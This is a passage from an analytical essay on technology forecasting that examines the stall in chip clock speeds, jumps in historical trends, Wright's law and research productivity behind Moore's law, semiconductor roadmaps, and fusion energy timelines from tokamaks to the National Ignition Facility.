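| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage at the old pace. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Keeping it fast at a lower supply voltage requires lowering the voltage at which it switches on, and each reduction of about a tenth of a volt in that threshold increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Without the usual voltage reductions, each new generation at a higher clock speed would have produced twice as much heat from the same area.

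Transistors could still shrink, so chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip and ran them at about the old speed. Intel's 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, while its largest Xeon of early 2014 had 4.3 billion. A forecaster who extended Moore's own measure, the number of components, would have done fairly well over those years, but one who extended clock speed, which many people also called Moore's law, would have been badly wrong.

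Intel overestimated how fast clock speeds would rise. In June 2001 it announced that its new transistors would allow chips to run at close to 20 gigahertz by about 2007. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap projected about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010. In October 2004 Intel canceled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that it had already announced.

Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, warned a conference of chip engineers in February 2001 that chips would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor if designs didn't change. But Intel's forecasters seem to have assumed that its engineers would overcome this obstacle because they had overcome so many before.

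### How often trends jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of progress, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the gain would have taken at the previous rate and subtracted the years it actually took. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and gained 200 units in five years, for example, the jump was 95 years.

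*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that 20 of its 38 measures had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Grace attributes these twelve measures' jumps to ten events. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy explosives release per unit of weight.

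These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary technology would jump, because the researchers deliberately chose measures that seemed likely to have jumped. Even in this group, only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. Some famous breakthroughs did not count as jumps by this measure. Penicillin did not produce a sudden enough drop in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one in the error rate of the winning programs.

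Large jumps seem to be more common in measures of a single feature than in measures of overall usefulness. AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years in 13 of the 16 measures that covered one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of the six that came closer to measuring what the product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Engineers can build an enormous ship if somebody will pay for it, but improving overall usefulness requires progress on several features at once. Both groups are small, so the difference is only suggestive.

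The study is less informative about changes of slope. In the first quarter with the new machines, the cost of sequencing fell by as much as it had previously fallen in two years. That is far below the ten-year threshold, and no later quarter would have passed it either. Yet the faster rate continued for four years and made the old forecasts useless. AI Impacts did note some changes of slope. For example, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41°C a year, but rose by 5.7°C a year after researchers discovered a new group of ceramic superconductors in the 1980s.

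AI Impacts also searched only for progress that was faster than expected. Its results would not include a stall like the one in clock speed, so forecasters can't use the study to estimate how often trends slow down.

### Which warnings came first

Before both accelerations, a better design was already working but was not yet reflected in the main record. American rocket planes passed the speed of sound in 1947 and were flying faster than the Fairey Delta 2 by 1953. The new sequencing machines were on sale more than two years before NHGRI's costs began to fall sharply. A forecaster who followed prototypes as well as records could have seen that faster progress was possible, although many promising prototypes never lead to anything.

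There was also a measurable warning that clock speeds would stop rising. The first Pentium produced about 5 watts of heat per square centimetre, and the last Pentium 4 produced about 100. Heat output can't keep increasing like that for long, whatever the theoretical ceiling on computing may be.

But chips had run into rising heat before, and the trend had survived. In the 1980s IBM's largest computers used fast bipolar transistors, which ran hotter with each generation. In the 1990s IBM replaced them with cooler MOS transistors, and progress continued. MOS chips were already standard in smaller computers by then, whereas in 2004 nobody had a transistor ready for mass production that would have let voltages keep falling. Rising heat was therefore a reason to look for a successor, and the lack of one was stronger evidence that the trend would end.

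The warning about supersonic airliners came from the public. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test reactions to the noise, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with it. Forecasters knew about this, and the forecast of 500 aircraft already assumed that airlines would avoid flying the planes over land. But they overestimated how many passengers would pay for speed on the remaining routes.

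The slowdown in sequencing was the hardest to foresee, because costs were falling at a record pace until a few months before it began. The best clue was that the rapid fall came from laboratories replacing Sanger machines, a switch they could make only once. In 1975, Moore separated a similar one-time gain, chip designers' use of wasted space, from the others and correctly forecast a slower pace. A forecaster in 2010 could have tried the same with sequencing.

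## Forecasting from effort: production, research and roadmaps

Forecasters can tie progress to effort instead of the calendar, measuring effort by how many units manufacturers build or how much companies spend on research. A calendar trend leaves out why a technology improves, so forecasters can't use it to predict what happens when the cause disappears. If effort causes progress, they can predict a slowdown when factories stop expanding or research budgets stop growing, without knowing where the ceiling is.

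### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the best-known rule of this kind in 1936. He found that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the average labour per aircraft fell by about 20%. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that this was a cumulative average, covering every aircraft built so far. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the first two average 80,000 and the first four average 64,000.

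Forecasters now usually apply the rule to the cost of the latest unit:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines the saving per doubling. For a 20% saving, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The formula is called Wright's law, or the experience curve. AI researchers use similar formulas, called scaling laws, to relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it.

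Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright offered three explanations and was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Workers get faster with practice, a long production run spreads machine setup time over more aircraft, and it also justifies buying tools that less skilled workers can use. A manufacturer with one very large order could make the last two savings without any previous experience.

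### Why production and the calendar give similar forecasts

Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production grows 30% a year. Each year cost is multiplied by 1.3^(−0.32), or 0.919, so it falls 8.1%. If cumulative production grows only 10% a year, cost falls 3.0% a year. In both cases the percentage is the same every year, as in a calendar trend. Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed this out in 1979.

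The two forecasts differ when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If a factory has built ten years' worth of output and continues at the same pace, cumulative production grows 10% in the next year and cost falls 3.0%. Ten years later, the same annual output adds only 5% to the total, so cost falls 1.6%. A calendar trend would still predict 3.0%.

In practice, growth in cumulative production rarely changes that much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, by Lafond and colleagues, gives figures for 51 technologies, and the table shows six of them. The fourth column combines the second and third using Wright's law.

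| Technology | Annual growth in cumulative production | Saving per doubling | Annual fall in cost, Wright's law | Annual fall in cost, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Memory chips | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

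Annual production can be erratic, but cumulative production changes more smoothly because it is a running total. For beer, the standard deviation of the growth rate was about 9 percentage points for annual production and less than 2 for cumulative production.

### Testing Wright's law against the calendar

Lafond and colleagues started with the 53 technologies from the earlier test of calendar trends. They dropped DNA sequencing because it had no production figures, and electric cookers because their production had not grown. They then ran hindcasts on the remaining 51, forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead.

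Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the calendar trend. Its advantage was clearest in the longest forecasts, but there were few of those. This is disappointing because the forecasts used actual future production figures. An earlier test by Alberth (2008), which measured the forecast period in doublings of production instead of years, found Wright's law far superior.

Lafond and colleagues also found that, in the great majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Both methods start from the latest cost and extend its recent rate of decline, so their forecasts are almost the same when cumulative production grows steadily. If a shortage of raw materials then pushes the real cost up, both forecasts are too low.

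Wright's law should do better when the growth rate of production has varied a lot, because a forecaster can then compare fast years with slow ones and estimate more precisely how much added production lowers cost. Growth varied enough for this in few of the 51 records.

Production figures can do little to improve a forecast, as the case of solar modules shows. World solar capacity doubled just over four times between 2013 and 2025. If the module price had fallen 23% with each doubling, it would have gone from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.37 in 2025 money, close to the $0.34 from Farmer and Lafond's calendar trend. Both figures are well above actual prices, even though the first uses the real growth in capacity.

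### Whether production causes the savings

The choice between the methods matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. If production causes the savings, paying for an extra doubling of solar capacity should make modules 23% cheaper. If progress depends only on time, the subsidy will not affect their cost.

Lafond and colleagues warn that the correlation between cost and production is well established but the causal link is not. Falling prices also increase sales, so causation can run the other way. They cite research on fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially.

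Cumulative production of isopropyl alcohol grew so slowly that a doubling would take about 30 years. A manufacturer that squeezed that doubling into one year should not expect to cut costs by 69%, because most of the saving probably came from improvements that would have happened anyway.

Wartime aircraft production is better evidence that making more of something lowers its cost, because governments didn't order bombers in response to falling prices. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour for each B-17 in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. At Curtiss's Buffalo plant, the hours needed for each C-46 transport fell from 113,000 to 49,500. But tools, designs and order sizes were also changing, so these falls don't measure the effect of experience alone.

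### How much research Moore's law required

Research is a more direct measure of the effort to improve a technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used a simple equation to study it:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a skilled worker's pay. This converts spending on equipment and materials into the number of people the same money could have hired.

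"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, and compares that steady growth with the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. Research effort rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

The figure depends on whose research counts. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold increase when they counted only research likely to concern chips, and a 26-fold increase under a broad definition. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but that is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. If chip progress has slowed since the 1970s, as the transistor counts of Intel's processors suggest, research productivity has fallen even further.

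The number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over the 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, or about 14% per doubling. If that trend continued and companies stopped adding researchers, the next doubling would take about 2.3 years instead of two, and the one after that 2.6. Six doublings would take almost 20 years. Chips would improve 64-fold in that time, instead of about 1,000-fold at the old pace.

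Progress in this calculation slows but never stops, because the equation has no ceiling. An S-curve fitted to the results would still have one, so a fitted ceiling may mean only that a research budget has stopped growing.

Chip research can't keep growing at nearly 7% a year indefinitely. At that rate it doubles about every ten years, much faster than the world economy, so it would take an ever larger share of the world's resources. The pace of Moore's law must eventually slow unless research becomes more productive, even if transistors are still far from any physical limit.

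### Objections to the chip result

The sharpest criticism is that steady exponential growth is the wrong standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so the need for more people is not surprising.

Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* illustrates the disagreement with American corn. From 1980 to 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Research productivity therefore held steady when measured in bushels, but fell when measured by percentage growth, which slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year.

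Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose the percentage measure to test an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can produce a fixed percentage of growth. The measure is adequate for forecasting chips because Moore forecast doublings, so anyone who extends his forecast needs to know how much effort the next doubling will take.

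Clancy also reports Kressel's objection to this measure. Kressel agrees that doublings have become harder but thinks transistor density is too narrow a measure, because engineers have improved chips in other ways, such as energy efficiency. Other critics argue that progress comes mainly from new technologies, not from improving old ones. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nicholas Bloom on Management, Productivity, and Scientific Progress*, Bloom answered that new fields are appearing, "but just not fast enough to offset the decline". The working paper supports this with figures for the whole American economy, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in productivity growth.

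Newer studies question whether research is to blame for that. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American companies' patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The link between a company's patents and its growth did not weaken, so they look elsewhere for the cause of slow growth. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that returns to research in American manufacturing doubled since the 1970s, although rivals now make each company's advances obsolete sooner.

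Neither study measured the effort behind each doubling of chip density, so neither overturns the chip result. Clancy's review also found few exceptions to the pattern that steady percentage gains require growing effort. But a company's profits and patents can rise while the technology it works on improves more slowly, so forecasters need a measure of the technology itself.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

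Chip companies have long treated Moore's doubling as a target, and from the late 1980s they planned for it together. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, drew up the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*. The American industry association published national editions in the 1990s. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. The foreword to the 2001 ITRS describes the roadmap as both a prediction of the industry's main trends for the next 15 years and guidance for the companies that had to bring them about.

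A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings and test equipment at about the same time. Different suppliers make these, and each product takes years to develop. A supplier has no customers if it finishes before the others, and it delays them if it finishes late. The roadmap gave the suppliers a common date. Its tables also marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so companies and governments could see where research was most urgent.

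The roadmaps of the 1990s underestimated how fast chip features would shrink. The 1994 edition forecast 130-nanometre features for 2004, the 1997 edition for 2003, and the 1999 edition for 2002. Manufacturers reached that size in 2001. Gargini reported in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* that features had previously taken three years to shrink to about 70% of their size, but had recently taken only two. Competition probably explains much of the change, because each company could see when its rivals planned to be ready and tried to beat them.

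Clock speed forecasts, by contrast, were too high. The 2005 ITRS still had clock speeds rising 17% a year until 2022, although they had stalled in 2004. The 2007 ITRS cut the rate to about 8%, starting from 4.7 gigahertz, and for the first time limited clock speed by the total power a chip could use. Even the lower rate would have given about 15 gigahertz by 2022, more than twice the top speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024.

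*Looking to the Future* compares an older roadmap with the chips of 2016. The roadmap's compilers expected factories to use silicon wafers up to 400 millimetres across, but in 2016 the wafers were still 300 millimetres. They also expected feature sizes to shrink slightly more slowly than they did, and did not foresee how many separate components would move onto the processor. Their forecast of 200 watts per chip was fairly close to the 250 watts of a large chip in 2016. A comparison of a few figures from one roadmap can't give an overall error rate.

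The last edition of the ITRS, dated 2015, came out in 2016. It forecast that transistor gates would stop shrinking around 2021 because smaller ones would no longer be worth the cost. Chip makers have since continued to fit more transistors on each chip, partly by changing the transistors' shape and packing them more tightly. By 2016 only a few companies could afford the most advanced factories, so they had less need for a public plan to coordinate with one another.

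### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

The roadmaps affected the events they predicted, which makes them hard to score. An equipment maker that believed the date for 130 nanometres would build its machine by then, which made the forecast more likely to come true. The $1,000 genome programme raises the same problem, because its target determined which research the government paid for.

However, publishing a target was not enough to achieve it. The industry also forecast faster clocks and larger wafers, and both forecasts failed. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and coordination could not change that. Larger wafers were physically possible, but equipment makers would have had to redesign most of their machines and doubted they would recover the cost. Smaller features succeeded because engineers could make them and customers paid for the result. Chips had also been improving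 exponentially for more than twenty years before the first roadmap, so coordination can't be the main reason Moore's forecast worked.

A phone maker in 1999 could use an accurate forecast of which chips would be on sale in 2002, whether or not the forecast influenced the outcome. But someone choosing a forecasting method for another technology should give the roadmaps less weight than an equally accurate forecast that nobody acted on, because the roadmaps' record shows what happens when a rich industry agrees on a trend and pays to continue it.

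Forecasters can make a prediction easier to judge by stating how much effort it assumes, as some fusion planners have done. If the assumed funding never arrives, a missed date is weak evidence that the forecasters misjudged the technology. Chip makers met their targets for feature size while their research effort was growing by nearly 7% a year, and they would probably have met them late on a flat budget.

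## Forecasting a threshold of unknown difficulty: fusion

Early computer chips and solar cells sold long before they were cheap, so forecasters had a record of prices or performance to extrapolate. Fusion has no such sales record, so its forecasters have had to predict when a plant would first generate more electricity than it uses.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It must be hotter than about 100 million degrees, which makes it a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Researchers mostly confine the plasma in one of two ways. A tokamak uses magnets to keep a thin plasma in a ring-shaped chamber for seconds or longer. In inertial confinement, lasers crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly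 apart.

### Gain and the triple product

Physicists measure the success of an experiment by its gain, Q:

Q = energy from fusion / energy used to heat the fuel

A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. A plasma ignites when fusion alone keeps it hot, so operators could switch off the heating.

In a tokamak, the gain depends on the plasma's density (n), its temperature (T) and its energy confinement time (τ), which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. The heat in the plasma is proportional to nT, so it escapes at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Fusion power is proportional to n² times a reaction rate, which rises roughly with T² between about 100 and 200 million degrees. Dividing n²T² by nT/τ leaves

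n × T × τ

This is the triple product, and it measures how large the fusion power is compared with the heat losses.

About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and heats it, while neutrons carry the rest away. In a steady plasma,

fusion power / 5 + outside heating = heat lost

Outside heating equals fusion power divided by Q, so the triple product needed to reach a given Q is Q/(Q + 5) times the value needed for ignition. This formula leaves out the energy the plasma radiates as light and X-rays.

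| Gain | Share of the ignition value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 86% |

A power plant would need a gain of more than 10. On these figures, a tokamak at breakeven would have to raise its triple product only fourfold to reach a gain of 10, so a forecaster tracking the triple product might expect power plants soon after breakeven.

That would be a mistake, partly because the triple product is an imperfect guide even to gain. Wurzel and Hsu warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) that extra temperature can't make up for low density or short confinement. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton set the tokamak record for the triple product in 1995, with a plasma at about 500 million degrees, but its gain in that experiment was only 0.16. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England had a lower triple product when it reached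 a gain of 0.63 in 1997, which is still the tokamak record for gain.

Gain also leaves out most of the electricity that a machine uses. John Holdren, a Harvard physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, gives an example in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). In a 2023 experiment, JET produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power from 35 megawatts of heating, a gain of about a third. But the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and a generator could have turned the fusion power into only about 7 megawatts of electricity, so JET was short of electrical breakeven by a factor of about 70.

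A fusion plant must also run for months at a time, withstand the neutrons it produces and sell electricity at a competitive price. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the plasma conditions as only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercial.

### Asking how many years away it is

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 sources from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how long fusion would take, then fitted one curve to the predicted waits for the first demonstration plant and another to those for the first commercial plant. The table gives the results for the demonstration plant and the date each wait implies.

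| Year | Fitted wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being decades away is wrong and that progress is accelerating. If the figures are right, the expected date for fusion slipped by almost 30 years between 1992 and 2012 and then stopped slipping.

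The evidence for this is weak, however. Only one source from before 2000, a 1989 report, gave a wait for a demonstration plant ("10 or 20 years"), so the first row of the table depends almost entirely on a single remark. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke. One is a writer's complaint that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy", and another comes from a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues counted both as forecasts of 50 years, arguing that people who repeat a number probably share the sentiment, which is a poor assumption when those people are making fun of the number.

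Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which show waits getting shorter since 1985, but neither trend is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope this steep about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. They attribute the steeper slope, 4.3 years per decade, to demonstration plants in one sentence and to commercial plants in the next. Only the second attribution matches their table of results.

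Even a reliable slope of that size would be bad news. If forecasters kept to the same date, the predicted wait would shorten by ten years every decade. A wait that shortens by only 4.3 years a decade means the predicted date is moving back by 5.7 years a decade.

Individual forecasts are easier to score. In February 1968, the physicist David Rose told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, which implies electricity by 2003 at the latest. Temming reprinted the prediction in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*.

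Peter Turchi, who has worked on plasma physics for 60 years, remembers a different pattern in *Fusion power's future*, a 2022 letter to Physics Today. He recalls that when the research was 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and when the research was 30 years old, the reactor was 30 years away. This is a recollection, not a data set, but it is what one would expect if researchers could judge the remaining difficulty only by how long they had already been trying.

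### Dates that depended on money

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) made the date of a demonstration reactor depend on funding. It set out five programmes, called Logics, each with its own date for the reactor. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
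|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Possibly never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II costs more than the two faster, more ambitious programmes because the government would have to keep the laboratories running for longer. The planners treated Logic III as the reference case. They expected its reactor in 1995 if the physics went unusually well and in 2005 if it went badly. Ten years was a very narrow range for a machine that depended on several others nobody had built.

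Congress adopted a similar goal in a 1980 law that called for a demonstration plant by 2000, but never provided the money. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, lists annual federal spending on magnetic fusion. The total from 1978 to 1998 was about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, less than a third of the cost of Logic III. Even Logic II required about $11 billion over those years. By 1998 annual spending was about $100 million, compared with the $654 million that Logic III assumed.

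The official dates had been slipping before the cuts. Earlier estimates had put a demonstration reactor in the mid-1990s, but in 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that one would not be possible until the late 1990s. In 1976, when the government chose a slower programme than Logic III, the date moved to 2005 to 2010. By 1984 officials were saying that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

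Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, blames the shortage of money. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he points out that the United States built no major magnetic fusion machine after TFTR. A 1990 review recommended a demonstration plant by 2025, assuming that the government would first build a smaller tokamak and nearly double the budget by 1996, but the government did neither. Dean thinks the smaller tokamak would probably have achieved ignition by 2004.

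His argument explains why nobody can call the 1998 forecast wrong, since its condition was never met, but it doesn't show that the money would have been enough. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976. By 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, but they didn't produce a demonstration plant either.

TFTR is a better test, because Congress did pay for it. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, and Congress expected it to demonstrate breakeven. It began operating at the end of 1982, did not burn deuterium and tritium in earnest until 1993, and reached a gain of at most 0.28. Paul Thomas, a physicist who worked at JET, told Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, that researchers had underestimated both "the scale of the endeavour" and the difficulty of getting funding. It seems fairest to conclude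 that more money would have brought fusion closer, but that the planners were also too optimistic about what each machine would achieve.

### Extending the triple product

Wurzel and Hsu's compilation makes it possible to test trend extrapolation on fusion. The table compares record tokamaks with T-3, the Soviet machine whose results persuaded other countries to build tokamaks.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (T-3 = 1) | Doubling time since previous row |
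|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 1 | – |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 160 | 1.0 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 6,000 | 1.5 years |
| 1991 | JET, England | 30,500 | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 39,500 | 9 years |

Over the whole period the triple product doubled every 20 months on average, faster than the number of components on a chip did. At that rate, a tokamak would have reached the level planned for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, in about 2000. ITER is now due to reach that level in 2039, and no tokamak has beaten TFTR's record in the meantime.

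A forecaster who looked at the doubling times could have predicted the slowdown. Early gains came from small machines that a single laboratory could build in a few years, whereas JET and TFTR each cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As with particle accelerators, the next gain depended on governments agreeing to pay for a much larger machine. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began planning ITER in the 1980s, but the partners did not sign the agreement to build it until 2006.

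The stall is therefore not evidence of a physical ceiling. It also doesn't prove that physicists could have kept up the old pace with more money, because bigger tokamaks take longer to design and build regardless of budget.

### Predicting a large tokamak from small ones

Designers need to know how a new tokamak will perform before they build it. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles exactly how turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, so designers use confinement scaling laws. They collect measurements from many existing tokamaks, fit a formula for the confinement time, and put the new machine's dimensions into it.

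The formula behind ITER's design dates from the late 1990s. Leaving out the terms for magnetic field, plasma shape and fuel, it is

τ ∝ I^0.93 × R^1.97 × n^0.41 × P^(−0.69)

Here I is the electric current in the plasma, R is the radius of the ring and P is the heating power. With everything else fixed, doubling the radius makes the confinement time 3.9 times as long, and doubling the current makes it 1.9 times as long. Doubling the heating power cuts it by 38%, because stronger heating makes the plasma more turbulent. For ITER, the full formula gives a confinement time of about 3.7 seconds.

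Such a formula is weak because it includes only effects that varied in the data. In the 1970s most tokamaks heated their plasma only by passing a current through it, so researchers couldn't see how much confinement would worsen under stronger heating. The 1976 plan did warn that, according to theory, heat losses would change in hotter plasmas. When researchers added powerful beams of particles around 1980, confinement got much worse. With the exponent above, ten times the heating cuts the confinement time to a fifth.

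Then in 1982 a German team unexpectedly found that a plasma could switch into a state with about twice the usual confinement. ITER's designers rely on this state. Within a few years, confinement had turned out first much worse and then much better than the existing formulas implied. Later formulas include both effects and draw on far more data, but they could miss an effect that appears only in larger or hotter plasmas.

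A forecast's reliability depends more on how far the machine lies outside the data than on how well the formula fits. ITER's projected confinement time is more than four times the 0.8 seconds that JET achieved in 1991. SPARC, a smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, should need only 0.77 seconds. But its plasma would be about ten times as dense as JET's was in that experiment, so its designers are extrapolating in density rather than confinement time. Neither forecast has been tested yet.

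### The National Ignition Facility

Physicists had detailed computer simulations of inertial confinement. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, began operating in 2009. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a fuel pellet inside. Livermore's simulations predicted that a pellet would ignite during a campaign that ended in September 2012.

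None of the pellets ignited. The fuel reached only about a third to a half of the pressure it needed. The pellets collapsed unevenly, and small features, such as the thin membrane that held each one in place, disturbed them more than the simulations had predicted. Researchers had checked the simulations against experiments on smaller lasers, which could not produce the same conditions.

They improved the pellets and the laser pulses over the next ten years. These figures are from Wurzel and Hsu.

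| Date | Gain |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 4.13 |

In December 2022, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered, which met the US National Academies' definition of ignition. Simulations had predicted that this would happen ten years sooner.

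Forecasters who extrapolated the trend would have made the opposite mistake. The gain roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2017, a doubling every two years, and at that rate it would have passed 1 in 2027. Instead it rose nearly eightfold in six months in 2021. When fusion heats the fuel enough to cause more fusion, a slightly better implosion releases far more energy. The August 2021 experiment produced about 25 times as much energy as the one in August 2017, even though its triple product was slightly lower.

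A forecaster who understood this could have expected a sudden jump near the threshold. But they would still have needed to know how close the experiments were to it, and the simulations had already been wrong about that.

### Company dates and Holdren's doubts

Private companies now give the earliest dates for fusion electricity. Helion Energy agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to run SPARC in 2027 and follow it with a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. In an industry survey cited by Takeda and colleagues, three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s.

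The government projects are slower. Britain aims to finish a prototype power plant by 2040. In 2018, ITER's managers planned to produce the first plasma in 2025. They now plan to start research in 2034 and to burn deuterium and tritium in 2039.

The companies' best argument is that they have better magnets. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's magnets, which use a superconducting tape that manufacturers could not supply in quantity when ITER was designed, should produce more than twice ITER's field. That would allow over 25 times the fusion power from the same volume, so SPARC's ring can have less than a third of ITER's radius. Smaller machines are also cheaper and quicker to build. Turchi, who works for a fusion company, notes that electric rocket engines, once the subject of the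 same 30-year joke, succeeded partly because engineers could test new versions often.

The published results are much less impressive than the plans. In Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 compilation, the private machine with the highest triple product is a tokamak built by the British company Tokamak Energy. Its triple product is less than 1% of TFTR's.

Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He argues that the remaining engineering problems are not much easier than reaching breakeven. Neutrons from the fuel would weaken the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, so operators might have to replace parts often, using remote equipment. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so the reactor would have to make its own from lithium. Even a working reactor might produce more expensive electricity than its competitors.

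He thinks laser fusion is further away still. NIF can fire about two shots a day, while a power plant would need around ten a second, over 400,000 times as many. He estimates that each pellet costs about $10,000, and that would have to fall to a few cents.

Some of Holdren's figures exaggerate the distance to commercial power. JET used so much electricity largely because it had copper magnets, and superconducting magnets need far less power. NIF's lasers are also an old, inefficient design. But better magnets don't reduce neutron damage, and no company has yet run a reactor long enough to find out how often it would need new parts. Holdren's date for commercial power therefore seems more plausible than the companies' dates. Helion's date of 2028 leaves almost no time for setbacks. SPARC could reach breakeven in the next few years, but that wouldn't settle when commercial power will arrive.

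### Which fusion forecasts held up

Every forecast date for fusion electricity that has passed so far has been wrong. Rose's forecast missed by more than 20 years. The 1990 review's date of 2025 has also passed, but that forecast depended on a funding condition that was not met.

Forecasts of a scientific result on a particular machine did better. In 2010 the computer scientist Danny Hillis bet that by the end of 2020 an experiment would produce more energy from fusion than it took to ignite it, and said that lasers were the most likely way. According to Long Now, the foundation that hosted the bet, he was two years too early. In the same year NIF's director, Ed Moses, said that the laser approach could deliver "clean fusion power this decade". Moses was much further off, as he was predicting an industry rather than a single experiment on an existing laser.

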